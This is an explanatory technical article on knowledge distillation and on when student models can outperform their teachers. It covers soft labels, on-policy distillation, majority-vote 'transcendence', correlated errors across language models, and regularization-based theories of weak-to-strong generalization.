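# Distillation chains and whether student models can surpass their teachers

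## What distillation is and what counts as surpassing a teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to shrink large models into small ones that need less computing power. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now also use it to pass on skills such as mathematical reasoning, to merge several specialised models into one, and to train new models on text that older ones generated. All of these uses raise the question of whether the teacher's ability is an upper limit for the student. The answer depends on what goes into the training besides the teacher's outputs and, to a surprising extent, on how the two models are compared.

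### How distillation changes the target

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In ordinary training the model predicts each next token of an existing text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. The quantity to minimise is

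data loss = −log p_student(actual next token)

averaged over all positions. This average is the cross-entropy, and lower is better. Researchers often report its exponential, the perplexity, instead.

Distillation swaps the target. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, replace the single correct token with the teacher's whole probability distribution over the vocabulary, the soft label. The student's loss is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from that distribution:

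KL(teacher, student) = Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

The sum runs over all tokens, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Many training runs use both targets at once. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, write the mixture as

loss = (1 − α) × data loss + α × KL(teacher, student)

so that α = 0 is ordinary training and α = 1 is pure distillation.

A small example shows the difference. In *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a teacher that looks at a picture and assigns probabilities of 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit. To apply the same numbers to text, suppose a sentence begins "Something rustled in the hedge, and out came a", the next word in the training text is "cat", and the student's current probabilities are those in the first row below. Training changes each token's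 score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability.

| | cat | fox | dog | rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's current probability | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Push from the actual next token | +0.50 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Push from the soft label | +0.22 | +0.10 | −0.04 | −0.28 |

Training on the actual next token lowers the probability of "fox" and every other token except "cat", while training on the soft label raises the probability of "fox" because the teacher gives it 0.2. In natural logarithms, the data loss is 0.69 and the KL term is 0.32, so with α at 0.5 the mixed loss is about 0.50. Mixing the losses this way has the same effect as training towards a single target halfway between the actual token and the soft label, with 0.86 on "cat" and 0.10 on "fox".

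Distillation began as model compression. In 2006 Cristian Buciluǎ, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil trained one small model to stand in for an ensemble, a group of models that vote or average their predictions. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed the approach further in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), and the thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) credits them with the term *distillation*. They softened the teacher's probabilities by dividing its scores by a number above one, called the temperature. (Language models use the same divisor when they generate text. Near zero, the model always gives its most probable token, and at one it samples from the distribution it has learned.) On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained alone and 74 when it also learned to match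 the large network's softened probabilities. The network trained alone had no protection against overfitting, so the comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation. Even so, distillation helped the student a great deal, bringing it close to its teacher but not past it.

### The variants

Soft labels require access to the teacher's probabilities, which the owner of a proprietary model may not provide. Distillation on generated text requires only permission to query the teacher. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the teacher answers a list of questions and the student trains on the answers with the ordinary next-token loss. The answers often include a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps before the final answer. If the teacher samples at temperature one,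 its text is an unbiased sample from its distribution, so with enough text the student has the same target as with soft labels. At lower temperatures, the text over-represents the teacher's most probable tokens, so the target is a sharpened version of the teacher's distribution.

Both methods share the weakness that the student trains on text written by the teacher or another author, but in use has to continue from its own mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token. The score is log p_teacher − log p_student, which is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. Training the student to maximise this score minimises the KL divergence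 in the opposite direction, KL(student, teacher), averaged over the student's own text.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a drawback of that reversal. When training scores only the tokens the student sampled, penalizing a bad token does not identify a good one, so alternatives to which the student gives almost no probability get little direct correction. On-policy distillation should therefore be better at making a student reliable than at teaching it something wholly new.

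In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, or a model with the same architecture that was trained earlier. The teacher can still be useful because it may receive information that the student does not. Song and Zheng describe versions in which the teacher receives a worked solution, a demonstration or feedback on an earlier attempt, while the student receives only the question and learns from the teacher's predictions.

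A distillation chain is a series of distillation steps in which each student becomes the next teacher. Fang, Lu and colleagues describe chains as a way to bridge a large size gap between teacher and student through intermediate models, and warn that errors can pass from stage to stage. Long chains of models trained on model-written data can end in model collapse, a loss of quality and diversity.

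### The ceiling argument

The case for a ceiling is short, and most people find it convincing when they first meet it.

1. Everything the student learns comes from the teacher's outputs.
2. The training loss is lowest when the student's output distribution is identical to the teacher's.
3. Two models with identical output distributions have the same expected score on any test that they take under the same conditions.
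4. Wherever the student fails to copy the teacher exactly, its score falls.

It follows that the student can score no higher than the teacher. Nobody disputes the third step, and the second is a property of the KL divergence. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) makes an information-theoretic version of the argument. It argues that a student network of a given width can represent only a limited number of the teacher's internal features. It then concludes that the student can never recover the rest, based on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

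The inequality is sound, but it limits information rather than test scores. Suppose a teacher answers every question correctly with probability 0.6 and spreads the remaining 0.4 over many wrong answers. An exact copy scores 60%, while a student that always gives the teacher's most common answer scores 100%, using no information beyond the teacher's outputs. The claim that every departure from the teacher lowers the score is therefore false in general, though it may well hold for a particular student and task. Later work has supplied proofs on both sides, for exact and inexact copies.

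Busbridge and colleagues trained students only on their teachers' soft labels, with α at 1. Some of the students still predicted real text better than their teachers did, because they had failed to copy some of the teachers' errors.

More often, though, the first premise fails, because nearly every student in the recent literature starts as a pretrained model with abilities of its own. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compare the student with its earlier, pretrained-only version to find which habits its later training strengthened, then reinforce those habits wherever the teacher's scores also favor them. A student with 8 billion parameters averaged 76.1% over six mathematics benchmarks, against 73.8% for its teacher, while plain on-policy distillation left the student below the teacher. A student with 1.7 billion parameters and the same teacher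 reached only 53.1%, so the method does not guarantee that a student will surpass its teacher.

Real data can also help a student surpass its teacher. Whenever α, the weight on the teacher's predictions, is below one, the student also learns directly from the text, which can correct the teacher's errors. Lu and Liu found that weaker teachers work best with a low α, which gives the text more weight.

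A student can also combine the skills of several teachers. If it learns mathematics from one specialist and programming from another, it may beat each of them on the two subjects combined without beating either in that teacher's own subject. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly this result from plain on-policy distillation. The student scored 46.4 in mathematics against the mathematics teacher's 46.0, and 60.6 in programming against the programming teacher's 61.2.

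A filter is a check that decides which teacher outputs to keep, such as a unit test for a program or an answer key. Suppose a teacher solves a problem in three of ten attempts. If an answer key is used to discard the seven failures, the student trains only on correct solutions, and the key adds knowledge that the teacher lacked. Rewards add knowledge in a similar way in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts.

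The teacher can also use more computation on the training examples than on an ordinary answer, by reasoning at length or taking a vote among many attempts. The student then learns to produce the resulting answers without the extra computation. These answers are already better than the teacher's ordinary output, so a student that only copied them perfectly would count as surpassing the teacher at its usual setting.

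Yang and colleagues moved the target in a different way. They took a model, improved a copy of it with reinforcement learning, and used the copy as the teacher for the original. The student's target was the teacher's distribution plus a further step in the direction in which reinforcement learning had moved it:

log p_target = log p_teacher + (λ − 1) × (log p_teacher − log p_original), up to a constant

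With λ at 1.25, the student scored 48.0 in mathematics against the teacher's 46.0. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's score only to 46.9. Increasing λ to 1.5 could make training unstable. The student's success also seems to depend on the two models being closely related. When the teacher was a much larger model, the same method beat plain on-policy distillation by 2.7 points, but the 4-billion-parameter student still scored only 45.3 against the teacher's 59.7.

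### What counts as surpassing

A student surpasses its teacher when it scores higher on a stated task, with the inference budgets of both models stated. The inference budget is the computation a model spends on answering, which depends on how many attempts it gets, how long each may be, and whether a search procedure or a scoring model helps choose among them. Much of the disagreement over whether students surpass teachers comes from claims that leave out one of these details or use a different measure.

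Many papers report that distillation beat a baseline, meaning the same student trained without a teacher. This is a different achievement, and Lu and Liu's results show how far apart the two can be. Their student, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 12.2 without distillation. With help from a weak teacher, whose own perplexity was 16.3, it ended up 1.2% worse than that baseline and far better than its teacher. With the strongest teacher, at 6.8, it improved on the baseline by 4% and stayed far behind. The student that surpassed its teacher would have done better without one. (Busbridge and colleagues also observed the capacity gap, in which a stronger teacher eventually produces a worse student.)

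A win on one task is weak evidence of greater general ability. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) states that for an overall win, the student must gain more on the inputs where it is better than it loses on the inputs where the teacher is better, so an average can hide large losses. The 8-billion-parameter student of Fang, Zhong and colleagues beat its teacher on only four of the six benchmarks, all of which tested school or competition mathematics. Margins also tend to be small. In *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026), which builds the teacher out of the student's own network, one student beat its teacher in mathematics by 36.2 to 35.3, and another matched its teacher in mathematics and did slightly worse in programming.

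The most striking reports of students beating their teachers come from comparisons with unequal budgets. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, beat its teacher on AIME24, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition. The student searched over many candidate solutions and used a separately trained model to score them, while the teacher answered without either aid. The result is evidence about how to spend computation, but it does not show that the student is better at mathematics when each model gets one attempt.

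The same measurements can support opposite conclusions about whether a student surpasses its teacher. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, into a student with 4 billion, and tested teacher and student on three sets of mathematics problems. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved in one attempt, and pass@k is the share solved at least once in k attempts, where k was 48 or 32 depending on the problem set.

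| | pass@1 | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 0.427 | 0.736 |
| Student after distillation | 0.549 | 0.791 |
| Teacher | 0.595 | 0.869 |

The student scores lower than its teacher when both get one attempt and when both get many. If the student gets 48 attempts and the teacher gets one, the student scores higher, 0.791 to 0.595. But the student would already have scored higher on that uneven comparison before distillation, 0.736 to 0.595. Pass@k also assumes that something can recognise the right answer among the 48 attempts, which is easy with an answer key and often impossible without one.

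## Mathematical results on exact imitation of one or many teachers

The ceiling argument is easiest to check for an ideal student with unlimited training data that reproduces its training distribution exactly. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out what such a student can achieve when several teachers of differing ability produce the data. Their teachers were human chess players, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that.

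### Exact copying averages the teachers

Suppose there are k teachers. Each training question x goes to one of them, picked at random with equal chances, and the student sees only the question and the answer y. The distribution that the student reproduces is then the average of the teachers' distributions:

p_student(y | x) = (1/k) × [p_1(y | x) + … + p_k(y | x)]

A reward function scores each answer, for example one if it is right and zero if it is wrong. R is a teacher's or student's expected score on a test question. Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as a student having a higher R than its best teacher.

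At temperature one, this cannot happen. An expected score is the sum, over all answers, of the answer's probability times its reward. Mixing the teachers' probabilities in equal parts therefore mixes their expected scores in equal parts:

R(student) = (1/k) × [R(teacher 1) + … + R(teacher k)] ≤ R(best teacher)

Teachers that score 50%, 60% and 70% produce a student that scores 60%, so the student would score higher by copying only the best teacher. With only one teacher, the student's score equals the teacher's. The proof holds for any reward function and any number of teachers, but it assumes that every teacher is equally likely to answer any given question.

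### Low temperature turns the average into a vote

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so when T is near zero the student almost always gives the most probable answer. If every teacher has one fixed answer to each question, the most probable answer in the mixture is the teachers' most common answer, so the student in effect takes a vote. If teachers spread their probability over several answers, the student adds up their probabilities, and a confident teacher counts for more than an uncertain one. The linearity proof no longer applies, because picking the largest probability is not a linear operation. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently low temperatures produce transcendence exactly when a student that always gives the most probable answer beats the best teacher.

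If three teachers each answer 60% of a set of yes/no questions correctly and their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.6³ = 21.6% of the questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%. The majority is therefore right on 64.8%, so a student that gives the majority answer beats every teacher. With nine such teachers, the majority would be right on 73%, and with 101, on about 98%. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states that the theorem requires voters who are equally competent, better than chance and independent, and who choose between exactly two options.

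If the teachers' errors are instead slips that vary from one attempt to the next, a student can score 100% near temperature zero by copying a single teacher with a 60% chance of being right on every question, as in the earlier counterexample to the ceiling argument. At that temperature the student gives the teacher's most frequent answer, which is the correct one. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for a teacher that normally gives the best answer but sometimes picks one at random. Correcting a teacher's fixed false beliefs still requires other teachers to outvote them.

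With more than two possible answers, the teacher does not even have to be right half the time. Suppose a teacher gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers, at 10% each. The right answer is the most probable one, so near temperature zero the student is always right. Now suppose that 45% of the teacher's answers express one misconception and the remaining 15% are spread over the other five wrong answers. The most probable answer is now always wrong. The student's accuracy at each temperature follows from the power rule:

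| Temperature | Errors spread evenly | 45% on one misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 38% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 24% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

The two teachers have the same accuracy, so a benchmark score is not enough to tell which one a student could surpass. Mild sharpening helps a little even in the misconception case, because it removes the scattered errors before the misconception becomes dominant.

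Sampling at low temperature can also let a student combine the expertise of specialist teachers. Suppose questions have ten possible answers, and each of two teachers is perfect in its own subject and guesses at random in the other's. On a test split evenly between the subjects, each teacher scores 55%. An equal mixture of the two teachers gives the right answer to every question a probability of 0.55 and each wrong answer 0.05. A student that imitates this mixture exactly scores 55% at temperature one and 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any number of specialists, again assuming that teachers outside their subject guess evenly and so do not favour the same wrong answer.

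### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues started from about a billion games played by people on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and another up to 1500. The models received no rules, ratings or board positions. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at settings rated roughly 1550, 1840 and 2140, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five tries.

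At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, above every player in their training data. They surpassed their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap.

In the blog post *Transcendence*, which shares the paper's title, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare the successful models to a novice who plays whatever move an auditorium of 1000-rated players shouts loudest. Each player blunders now and then, but most of them seldom blunder at the same time. Consistent with this, when Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to analyse 100 games by the model capped at 1000, they found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points on average and by more than 5 in some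 positions, with most of the benefit coming from relatively few positions.

They attribute the failure of the 1500 model to a lack of diversity. In their account, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes scattered mistakes, and a vote removes those mistakes. A 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes scattered mistakes, because 1500-rated players tend to share the same gaps in knowledge. In support, they measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times. Variety was greatest in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500.

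This evidence is thin. It comes from three datasets and leaves out most middlegame positions because they hardly ever recur, and varied moves are not the same as independent errors. All three models also ended up near 1500, as one would expect if that were the limit for a small network that plays without seeing the board. An older project gives some reason to prefer this simpler explanation. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues trained nine networks to predict human moves from the position, one for each level from 1100 to 1900. They report that each network plays above the level of its training games, and they too compare the effect to a committee. Zhang and Malach put the weakest of the nine, which learned from players rated 1100 to 1200, at around 1500. If voting still helps at 1900, a lack of diversity at 1500 cannot be the full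 explanation.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Transcendence*, one commenter dismissed the result as "a simple ensemble effect" that breaks down at the high end, where it would matter most. The comparison to ensembles is fair, and Zhang and colleagues make it themselves. They also state that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. The claim that the effect breaks down at the high end rests on the 1500 model alone. Zhang and colleagues also report that lower temperatures improved several language models on a reading-comprehension test, but they did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so this result does not show whether the models surpassed those people.

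### Teachers who write about what they know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the voting effect denoising and distinguishes it from two others. In selection, teachers write more often about the subjects they know. In generalization, the student answers questions that no teacher could answer. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) had already distinguished similar mechanisms, which it called noise, specialization and interpolation. Cunningham argues that the first two can make a model better than the best person overall, but that beating the best person on each individual question takes something more, such as interpolating between what different people know.

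Selection drops the assumption that every teacher is equally likely to answer every question, which removes the ceiling on the student's accuracy at temperature one. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, so each averages 60% on a balanced test. If the specialist writes 80% of the training answers in each field, the student's accuracy at temperature one is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, without any voting. If both write equally about everything, it is 60%. If each specialist writes only 20% of the answers in their own field, it is 42%.

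Abreu and colleagues state the condition for two teachers, a and b. Let r_a and r_b be their expected rewards on a question, and let g_a and g_b be the shares of training answers to that question that come from each. The student can beat both only if

average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0

over the test questions. To see why, note that the student's lead over a is the average of g_b × (r_b − r_a), and its lead over b is the average of g_a × (r_a − r_b). Both must be positive, and their sum is the expression above. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If a is better on every question and writes most where its advantage is largest, the inequality holds, yet the student still does worse than a.

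Text on the web meets this condition only to the extent that knowledgeable people write more than ignorant ones. A developer with several teacher models can meet it deliberately by sending mathematics questions to the mathematics specialist and programming questions to the programming specialist.

Abreu and colleagues tested all three effects on an invented world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as who governs a fictional country. The names were new, so a pretrained model could not have learned any of the facts beforehand. Each simulated teacher had correct information about some facts and false information about others, and the student learned from short paragraphs the teachers wrote.

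For denoising, the teachers' false beliefs were random and independent. With 100 teachers who each knew only 20% of the facts, a student based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature one, its accuracy stayed close to the teachers'. For selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise and varied how closely the teachers kept to areas they knew. The student's accuracy rose as the teachers kept more closely to those areas. With enough teachers, it approached 100%, even though each teacher knew just 1% or 10% of the facts.

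The theory of exact imitation cannot determine how a student will generalize, because a student that matches its training data perfectly could still give any answer to a question the data never covered. Abreu and colleagues studied generalization with two-hop questions, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received, where one teacher can identify the screenwriter and another can identify the award. They argue that a student biased toward simple solutions will learn to chain facts together once memorising the two-hop examples would take more storage than the single facts plus a fixed amount for the ability to chain them.

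They then trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the single facts and on 80,000 two-hop examples in which one teacher knew both steps. On questions that needed two teachers' knowledge, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for guessing the most common entity of the right type. Describing the single facts in more varied language raised the score to 37%. Training the model to name the intermediate entity before the final answer raised it to over 60%, because each step then became a fact that some teacher had written down. The 80,000 examples well outnumbered the 54,500 facts, so unless chaining is very complex, the model should have scored much higher than 34% according to the simplicity argument. Real networks evidently combine their teachers' knowledge less readily than that argument assumes.

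### Whether language models make independent errors

Language models learn from much the same web text, so their errors overlap heavily, unlike the random, independent false beliefs that are easy to assign to simulated teachers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, where random choice would give 33% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. A developer looking for strong teachers will therefore tend to pick ones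 that make similar mistakes.

Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong options are tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for how tempting each option was to the other models in their set of 38, and pairs still agreed more than chance would predict. On a scale where zero is chance, the excess was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 for the least similar, so choosing dissimilar teachers should help. The corrected figures understate the problem for voting, though, because a tempting wrong answer can win the vote whatever the reason the models share it.

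A simple formula converts correlation into lost votes. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine models worth about 2.2. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the main dataset, where independent voters of the same ability would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8% there, and on two further datasets the best single model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The right answers in this study were the majority opinion of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. The pattern also appears on questions with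 firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% against 90.5% for the best one.

Adding teachers does not solve the problem. By the formula above, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent voters. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of only 0.1, who are equivalent to about ten independent ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives an upper limit on a panel's accuracy. In its model, a voter errs when a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a threshold, and every pair of voters' scores has the same correlation. If each voter is right 60% of the time and the scores have a correlation of 0.4, the formula limits accuracy to about 66% even with unlimited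 voters, barely more than three independent voters achieve.

Voting sometimes works among closely related systems. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers built on the same underlying model but given different examples and inputs, and their majority vote was 87.7% accurate, higher than any of the three alone. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among different models can identify correct reasoning better than a model trained to score it, but only to the extent that the models make different errors.

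These are all votes at the time of answering. They indicate what an ideal student could gain by copying the voters and sampling near temperature zero. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) directly tested distillation from several teachers by compressing large models for tabular data into small, fast ones. In that experiment, the extra teachers contributed almost no new information. Averaging several teachers' soft labels improved the score, on a scale from zero to one, by less than 0.001 for students that already fitted a single teacher closely and by 0.006 for students that fitted poorly.

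Distillation probably makes the problem worse. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) lists distillation, shared pretraining data and similar alignment training among the likely reasons why models from different families fail together. Two students of the same teacher can inherit the same misconceptions, which would then be the majority answer in the training data of a third model that learns from both.

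Independence is therefore a poor assumption when the teachers are language models. Denoising can still remove each model's random slips, which is why voting over many samples from a single model often improves its answers. Selection does not require independent errors and may offer much larger gains. On the Colombian law questions, voting was right 84.3% of the time, while at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time. Closing most of that gap would require training data that favours whichever models were right on each question, which takes an answer key or some other way of knowing which model to trust.

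## Mathematical results on students that do not copy exactly

Real students depart from their teachers because they have limited capacity, stop training early or start with knowledge of their own. Whether a departure helps depends on its direction. For numerical predictions judged by squared error, simple algebra gives the rule:

student's error = teacher's error + average of (student − teacher)² − 2 × average of (truth − teacher) × (student − teacher)

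Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, use a version of this identity to distinguish imitating the teacher well from doing the task well. If the truth is 10 and the teacher predicts 7, a student that predicts 8 beats the teacher and one that predicts 6 does worse. Over many inputs, the student beats the teacher if its departures from the teacher's predictions tend towards the truth strongly enough for the last term to outweigh the one before it.

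Several theories give reasons to expect such a lean. Many of them concern weak-to-strong training, in which a more capable model learns from a less capable one. Burns and colleagues prompted this work with an experiment in which GPT-4, trained on GPT-2's labels, outperformed GPT-2.

### Regularization

Regularization is any constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, proved that each round of self-distillation adds more of it. Their model picks the smoothest function whose average squared error on the training labels stays within a set tolerance. The function's predictions then replace the labels, and the process repeats. If the labels are written as a sum of patterns, from smooth to jagged, each round multiplies the strength of a pattern by

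d / (c + d)

where d is large for smooth patterns and small for jagged ones, and c is a positive number that depends on the tolerance. Jagged patterns therefore fade faster.

Suppose the true function has strength 10 on a smooth pattern and 0 on a jagged one, and noise in the labels has added 3 to the jagged pattern. Let each round multiply the smooth pattern by 0.95 and the jagged one by 0.5. (In the real procedure c changes between rounds, so these factors would too.)

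| | Smooth pattern (truth: 10) | Jagged pattern (truth: 0) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | 10 | 3 | 9.00 |
| Teacher | 9.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| First student | 9.03 | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| Second student | 8.57 | 0.38 | 2.17 |
| Third student | 8.15 | 0.19 | 3.48 |

The first student beats the teacher because it loses more noise than signal. By the third, little noise is left to remove and the loss of signal dominates. Eventually the function collapses to zero everywhere. Mobahi and colleagues prove that this takes at least

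(typical size of the labels / permitted error − 1) / κ

rounds, where κ is the ratio of the largest d to the smallest. They also ran more than ten rounds on image classifiers. Test accuracy rose and then fell, as the theory predicts, although real networks meet its assumptions only approximately.

In *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, Das and Sanghavi (2023) tested whether distillation in linear regression does more than correct for an under-regularized teacher. Their student trains on the teacher's predictions and the original noisy labels, again weighted α and 1 − α. Raising α reduces the influence of the noise but increases the systematic error that comes from shrinking the signal. They prove that the best self-distilled student sometimes beats the best-tuned single model, for example when the signal is strongest in the directions in which the inputs vary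 most. They also prove that in other problems it never does, at any level of noise.

When the labels are noisy enough, the best α is greater than one. If the label is 10, the teacher predicts 7 and α is 1.5, the student's target is 1.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 10 = 5.5, which is further from the label than the teacher's prediction. Das and Sanghavi found that values of α above one worked best on several image datasets after they corrupted 30% or 50% of the labels.

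Their result for classification is more dramatic. A fraction p of the labels in a two-class problem is flipped, and the student sees only the teacher's soft labels. For one strength of regularization, the student classifies every example correctly and the teacher does not when p is between 37.5% and 46.1%. With 40% flipped, for example, the teacher is right on only 60% of examples. Below that range the teacher is already perfect, and above it the student fails too. The student can do better because correctly labelled examples pull the predictions for similar, mislabelled ones towards their true class. If the teacher gives a mislabelled example a 0.4 probability of belonging to its true class, the teacher is still wrong, but the student trains on a target of 0.4 instead of 0, and the same pull can raise its prediction above 0.5. The proof assumes unlimited data, no overlap between the features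 of the two classes, and equal similarity between all examples within a class.

*Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) keeps the original labels in every round and gives each round its own weight α. If the weights are well chosen, extra rounds cannot hurt, because a weight can switch a round off. For inputs that vary in r independent directions, the paper constructs problems in which r rounds reduce the avoidable error to at most about 1/r of what the best-tuned single model can achieve. In these problems, the signal lies entirely along the direction in which the inputs vary most. The proven advantage over a single round of self-distillation is much weaker, because it includes a constant of about 1/500 and so is not guaranteed until r exceeds roughly 500. On real regression datasets, repeated self-distillation reduced squared error by up to 47%.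 Choosing the weights requires held-out data with real labels, which is information the teacher did not supply.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, removed the original labels and gave the student only the teacher's predictions on new inputs. Both models use ridge regression, which adds to the loss a penalty λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The best penalty for the teacher is

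λ* = noise variance × number of input dimensions / number of labelled examples

With a noise variance of 0.5, 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 examples, λ* is 0.25. If the teacher's penalty is 0.25 or more, no student in this setting can beat it. If the teacher's penalty is lower, a student with more examples than dimensions can always beat the teacher by using a small penalty. A student with fewer examples than dimensions needs a penalty within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works.

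In this setting, the sceptic is right that the student only corrects the teacher's poor tuning. The result differs from Das and Sanghavi's because Moniri and Hassani assume that the signal is spread randomly over all directions and that the inputs vary equally in each. Under these assumptions, a well-tuned teacher already learns all it can from its data.

### Stopping before the errors arrive

Stopping training early also regularizes a student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The teacher has few units and trains on unlimited correct data, so all its errors come from its small size. The student has far more units and trains only on the teacher's predictions. It learns broad patterns first and the teacher's spurious fine patterns later, so it does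 best if training stops in between.

They also prove that a teacher with error e cannot produce a student whose error is much below e², on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. For example, suppose an optimally trained teacher has an error of 0.1 on a target made of a single pattern. It reproduces the pattern at 0.9 of its true strength, and this shortfall contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to its error. The other 0.09 comes from spurious patterns. A student whose training stops at the best time drops all the spurious patterns but keeps the 0.01. It cannot restore the missing strength, because it starts from zero and trains towards the teacher's predictions, so its version of the pattern never becomes stronger than the teacher's.

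For networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, Medvedev and colleagues guaranteed an error of about e to the power 1.49. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, improved this to e², up to a constant factor, for targets made of patterns of equal complexity. Their formulas rest on an approximation that closely matches their simulations. They also describe when the gain shrinks or vanishes:

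- A student that trains to the end reproduces the teacher, errors included.
- A teacher too small to learn any of the target passes on nothing useful.
- A target that mixes simple and complex patterns may need a different stopping time for each, so one stopping time cannot achieve the full gain.

The benefit can also grow with scale. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that in similar networks with a ridge penalty, the student's test error can fall faster than the teacher's as resources grow.

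### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, bound the student's gain by its misfit, the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's after training:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

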